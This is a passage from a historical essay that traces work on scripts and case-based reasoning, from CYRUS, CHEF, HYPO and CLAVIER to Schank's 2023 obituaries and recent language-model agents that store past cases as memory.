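AutoSlog proposed 1,356 definitions, and a first-year student needed only eight hours to review them and pick out about 375 good ones. Lehnert, Cardie and colleagues' report on the 1992 test, *University of Massachusetts*, compares this dictionary with the handmade one, to which the group had added 76 of AutoSlog's definitions. On two sets of articles, the AutoSlog version reached 93% and 87% of the handmade version's combined score.

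The eight hours do not include the time people had already spent filling in tables for the 1,300 articles AutoSlog learned from. Lehnert and Sundheim estimated that doing this properly takes two weeks to a month per hundred articles, so the whole set represents between six months and a year of labour. The 1992 test was also about terrorism again, so it could not show that the method would work on other subjects. Riloff later removed the need for these tables with a version that used only two sets of articles, relevant and irrelevant, and looked for patterns more common in the relevant ones. She became a professor at the University of Utah. Claire Cardie, who had worked on CIRCUS with her, went to Cornell and also turned to programs that learn from text.

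Much the same happened among Wilensky's students at Berkeley. Peter Norvig, whose thesis program had kept its knowledge in a handmade database, later directed research at Google. Marti Hearst showed in 1992 that a program could collect facts from stock phrases. A program that searches for "such as" can extract from "the bow lute, such as the Bambara ndang" that a Bambara ndang is a kind of bow lute, just as a reader who has never heard of one can.

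Dan Jurafsky, another of Wilensky's students, returned to scripts in *Unsupervised Learning of Narrative Event Chains* (2008), where he and Nathanael Chambers had a program learn them from newspaper text instead of writing them by hand. The program followed one participant through each article and noted which verbs applied to that person. If articles often describe the same person being arrested and convicted, the two events probably belong to the same chain. A second step estimated the order of the events.

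To test the chains, Chambers and Jurafsky removed one event from a sequence in a real article and had the program rank all the candidates to replace it. The correct event ranked 36% better on average than with a method that counted which verbs appeared in the same article, regardless of who was involved. DeJong wrote 48 scripts by hand, whereas this program could find chains for any subject that newspapers covered often enough. Its chains were much cruder than his scripts, though, because they recorded which events tend to occur together, and roughly in what order, but not why one leads to another.

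Large language models learn from far more text and can easily list the steps of a restaurant visit, but it is less clear whether they can identify which steps depend on which. Lal, Cohen and colleagues, including Chambers and Raymond Mooney, a former student of DeJong, tested this with cooking recipes in *CaT-Bench* (2024). They asked models whether one step had to come before another or just happened to. The best score, on a measure that combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.59 without examples and 0.73 with examples and a request to explain the answer. The models tended to say that a dependency existed, perhaps because they treated the order on the page as a necessary one. Newer models may do much better. SAM could have answered such a question about its one restaurant, because Cullingford had written the causal links into the script.

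## Case-based reasoning from CYRUS to language models, and the 2023 obituaries

FRUMP kept nothing from a story once it had printed the summary. Janet Kolodner, another of Schank's doctoral students, built CYRUS, a program that stored events from the lives of two American secretaries of state, Cyrus Vance and Edmund Muskie, and could later answer questions about those events. *Retrieval and Organizational Strategies in Conceptual Memory* (Kolodner, 1980) describes the program.

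### CYRUS and Mrs. Begin

Kolodner wanted a memory that would not slow down as it filled up. A program that checks every stored meeting to find one takes longer with each meeting it adds. People don't seem to search this way, and they find it hard to list all the museums they have visited. CYRUS therefore reached events only through indexes and never searched a whole category.

The categories, which included diplomatic meetings, trips, speeches and state dinners, were a version of Schank's memory organization packets, so CYRUS filed each event by what set it apart from the others. It indexed diplomatic meetings by the particular person, country and topic, but not by "foreign diplomat", because that index would have led to nearly all of Vance's diplomatic meetings. When a second event fell under an index that already led to one, CYRUS created a smaller category there, recorded what the two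 events shared, and filed both by their remaining differences.

Some of the resulting generalisations were wrong. CYRUS had inferred from Vance's first few trips to Europe that such trips include a press conference. When it processed a story about Vance flying to Madrid, it inferred a press conference that the story didn't mention. CYRUS reviewed the category and dropped the generalisation when it processed the sixth European trip.

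The indexes also let CYRUS answer "no" without checking everything. Suppose someone asks whether Vance has met the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, about Afghanistan. If the index for Gromyko leads to only one meeting, and that meeting was about arms control, there was probably no meeting about Afghanistan.

The question that people quoted most was "Has your wife ever met Mrs. Begin?", addressed to Vance about the wife of the Israeli prime minister, Menachem Begin. CYRUS kept no record of Mrs. Vance's activities and had no category for meeting people, so it had to work out where an answer would be:

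1. Vance and his wife are a family, and the events CYRUS associated with families were social occasions.
2. If Mrs. Begin was at a social occasion with the Vances, her husband was probably there too.
3. Vance and Begin know each other through their jobs, which suggests a political occasion.
4. The political social occasions in memory were parties, dinners and state dinners, so CYRUS searched those for one with both couples.

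CYRUS found a state dinner in Israel and answered yes. In *Memory in Story Invention*, Dehn pointed out that a novelist who needed the two women to meet would go through much the same steps and might well choose the same setting. Dehn was designing a program to write stories, and took this as a sign that inventing an event is a lot like remembering one.

The same method can miss things. If the two women had met at a museum without their husbands, CYRUS would not have searched there. Kolodner accepted this limitation so that the program could search only the relevant parts of memory, and noted that people forget things in the same way until someone gives them a hint.

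She had taken the strategies from people's accounts of how they remember. One man, asked for the most famous person he had met, first thought of politics as a way to be famous, then of the rallies he had been to, and then remembered meeting George McGovern. Such accounts make the theory plausible, but they are weak evidence for it because people can report only the steps they notice.

How much CYRUS learned depended on what it was given. People had coded most of the Vance events by hand from newspapers, while the Muskie events all came from FRUMP. The two memories started with identical categories. These are the generalisations that each later held about meetings with Russians:

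| Feature | Vance | Muskie |
|---|---|---|
| Who attends | Gromyko, the foreign minister | Gromyko, the foreign minister |
| Topic | the SALT arms talks | none recorded |
| Place | Moscow | no common place |

The missing place reflects a real difference between the two men's experiences, but the topic is missing because FRUMP usually failed to extract it. A meeting can be about anything, so no script could predict its topic.

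Michael Lebowitz's program IPP worked in a similar way on stories about terrorism. Lebowitz's *IPP Program Description* says that the program used generalisations from the stories it had read to help it understand new ones. After several reports of kidnapped businessmen in Italy, for instance, it could come to expect the next Italian victim to be a businessman.

### CHEF and the soggy broccoli

CYRUS recorded which features occurred together, but not why, and it only answered questions. Kristian Hammond, one of the students who had extended FRUMP to supply CYRUS with news, wanted a program that used its memories to solve problems. His program CHEF (1986) created Szechwan recipes by altering ones it already had.

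When asked for a stir-fry with beef and broccoli, CHEF retrieved the closest stored recipe, beef with green beans. It replaced the beans with broccoli and added a step for chopping it. Then it simulated the new recipe using rules about what cooking does to food. In the simulation, the broccoli came out soggy, but the dish was supposed to have crisp vegetables.

CHEF traced the failure through the rules. The beef released liquid as it fried, and the broccoli went soggy because it cooked in that liquid in the same pan. In general terms, one step had a side effect that spoiled the conditions for a simultaneous step. CHEF stored its repair methods under abstract patterns like this one, an application of Schank's thematic organization packets. One method for this pattern was to split the step in two, so the repaired recipe fried the beef and broccoli separately and combined them at the end.

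CHEF stored the repaired recipe under the goals it met and the problem it avoided. It also recorded stir-frying meat together with a crisp vegetable as a warning sign. When someone later asked for chicken and snow peas, CHEF predicted that the vegetables would turn soggy and started from the beef and broccoli recipe, which already solved that problem.

CHEF could learn a useful lesson from one failure, which goes well beyond noticing that two things tend to occur together. But the cooking was only simulated. Hammond wrote the simulation's rules, so CHEF could discover only mistakes that those rules already implied.

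In 1994 Agnar Aamodt and Enric Plaza described case-based reasoning as a four-step cycle, and their description became the standard account. A program retrieves a similar case (the green bean recipe), reuses its solution (with broccoli in place of beans), revises the result if it fails (by cooking the ingredients separately) and retains the new case for later.

### Courtrooms, ovens and help desks

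Case-based reasoning also had origins outside Schank's group. Lawyers argue from past cases, and Edwina Rissland, who had earlier studied the role of examples in mathematics, separately developed work on legal reasoning at the University of Massachusetts. Her student Kevin Ashley built HYPO, a program that generated arguments about trade secret disputes.

HYPO compared cases along dimensions that favour one side or the other. For example, the more outsiders a company has told about its secret, the weaker its claim that anyone stole it. Given a new dispute, HYPO found the precedents that best supported each side, then looked for differences from the new case that the opponent could point out. HYPO had to produce the best arguments for both sides and did not adapt an old solution, whereas CHEF had to produce one recipe that worked.

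Kolodner moved to Georgia Tech, where her group built programs for settling disputes, designing things and diagnosing faults in cars. She edited the proceedings of an American workshop on case-based reasoning in 1988, and an international conference series began in 1995. Recipes remained a popular test problem. *Computer Cooking Contest*, edited by Nauer and Wilson (2015), contains the papers for a contest at that year's conference in Frankfurt, almost thirty years after CHEF.

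The best-known early industrial system was CLAVIER, at the aerospace company Lockheed. Lockheed made aircraft parts from composite materials and cured them in a large pressurised oven. Whether a part cured properly depended on what else was in the oven and where. Lockheed had tried mathematical models and rule-based expert systems without success. The oven's operators already based new loads on earlier ones that had turned out well, and CLAVIER did the same. It took a list of parts waiting to be cured, found the most suitable past load and suggested a new one based on it. Each case recorded little more than the rough shapes of the parts and their positions. Lockheed used the system daily, and its developers reported that it had almost eliminated scrapped parts and saved thousands of dollars.

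CLAVIER succeeded because people could see which loads had worked, even though nobody had a good theory of the oven. Another early system handled manufactured items that did not meet their specifications. Its builders started with rules, but the experts found it increasingly hard to express their knowledge that way, so the builders switched to cases and had the new version in use by mid-1990.

Help desks suited the method for much the same reason, since customers keep reporting similar faults and staff already have records of what fixed them. The computer maker Compaq built SMART for its support staff, and later QuickSource, which customers could use themselves.

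### Indexes, adaptation and upkeep

A case is useful only if the program can find it when it is relevant. In Kolodner's account, a good index singles out a few events and predicts something else about them. CYRUS once filed a welcoming ceremony in Madrid under "summer", which linked it to another summer ceremony that had nothing else of interest in common with it. CYRUS could discard such an index after enough examples, but someone had to decide in advance which kinds of features it should consider. Filing every event under every feature would make the memory grow far too fast.

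Adapting an old solution is often harder than finding it. CHEF needed rules about liquids, textures and chopping to change one vegetable, and those rules applied only to cooking. Many commercial systems avoided the problem by showing users a similar case and letting them adapt it themselves. That can be very useful on a help desk, but it leaves out automatic adaptation, the part of the theory that CHEF was built to demonstrate.

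A growing memory also needs maintenance. *A Case Study of Maintenance of a Commercially Fielded Case-Based Reasoning System* (Watson, 2001) describes a program that helped engineers specify heating and air-conditioning installations. Its store of cases grew quickly and filled up with near-duplicates, which a simple algorithm could find and remove. Obsolete cases were harder to deal with. CYRUS had an early form of the duplication problem. It could store a single meeting twice if one news story said that Vance had met Gromyko in Moscow and another said that he had attended a meeting about arms control.

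### The obituaries

Schank died on January 29, 2023, two months after the release of ChatGPT. Lohr judged in *In memoriam*, an obituary for the New York Times, that programming computers to carry out Schank's ideas had "proved impractical", and that progress eventually came from statistical pattern-matching instead. Lohr also quoted the psychologist Steven Pinker, who remembered Schank as required reading for a graduate student in the late 1970s.

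Lohr is right about statistical methods, and several researchers trained in Schank's tradition had turned to them by the 1990s. "Impractical" fairly describes the story-understanding programs, but it is too broad given CLAVIER and the help desks.

The obituary also mentions that computers at the time were big, slow and expensive, but this explains less than it seems to. FRUMP took 91 seconds of computer time to read the report of Vance's arrival in Madrid, and CYRUS took another 54 to file the events. A faster machine would have cut those times, but people would still have had to write the scripts for press conferences, summits and state dinners that FRUMP needed before it could follow a secretary of state. Five people contributed to them. DeJong had already found that FRUMP's errors on the news wire came mostly from missing words and scripts.

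Some of what Lohr wrote about ChatGPT is now out of date. He wrote that it had "no semblance of common sense or real-world understanding". Whether or not they understand, which is Searle's question again, the leading models of 2026 easily infer the unstated events in a story like SAM's, carry out long programming jobs and prove difficult theorems. The obituary also reported a view among computer scientists that adding facts about the physical world and structured reasoning could overcome the models' weaknesses. Much of the improvement in reasoning came from further training, in which models learned to work through problems step by step, rather than from knowledge that people wrote down in Schank's manner. The models still make some bizarre mistakes, as the obituary warned.

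### Language models with a store of cases

Hammond, by then a professor at Northwestern, told Lohr that language models were the partner technology that would allow Schank's work to "become real". A good argument for this is that language models can do what were the two hardest parts of case-based reasoning. They can compare a new problem with old ones by meaning, without hand-made indexes, and rewrite an old solution without a special set of rules for each subject.

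Like SAM, an ordinary language model does not change with use, so it keeps nothing from one conversation to the next. Developers can get around this by saving records of past work as cases and giving the model the relevant ones.

Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *Memento* and called it case-based reasoning. Their system answers research questions by planning a series of searches and other steps. It saves each plan and whether it worked, then retrieves similar plans when a new question arrives. On sets of questions unlike those in its memory, the stored cases raised accuracy by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points. The system also scored 87.9% on the validation questions of GAIA, a test for AI assistants, but that result is weaker evidence that the cases helped, because the system had three attempts per question and relied on strong commercial models.

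*ReasoningBank* (2025), by Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, is closer to CHEF because it draws lessons from failures as well as successes. After each task, a language model writes a short general lesson, and the program retrieves relevant lessons for later tasks. On WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, this raised the success rates of three models by 8.3, 7.2 and 4.6 percentage points compared with the same models without memory.

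The researchers also tested the effect of including failures. On the shopping tasks, success rose from 46.5% with lessons from successes alone to 49.7% when they added lessons from failures. An older method, which stored reusable routines, dropped from 44.4% to 42.2% when they gave it the failures too. Hammond had made a similar point with the broccoli, that a record of a failure is useful if it comes with an explanation of what went wrong.

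These gains are real but modest, and most of the ability still comes from the underlying model. They support Hammond's prediction for the memory side of Schank's work. Because both systems store their cases as ordinary text, the gains are not evidence for conceptual dependency or scripts.

A larger memory can also do harm. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025), Xiong, Lin and colleagues found that when a new task closely resembles a stored one, the model tends to produce similar output, including any mistakes. If the program then saves that output as another case, the error spreads. Adding and deleting cases selectively improved results by about 10 percentage points on average, compared with letting the memory grow unchecked. Language models have made old cases much easier to find and adapt, but someone still has to decide which ones to keep, as Watson did with the air-conditioning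 records.
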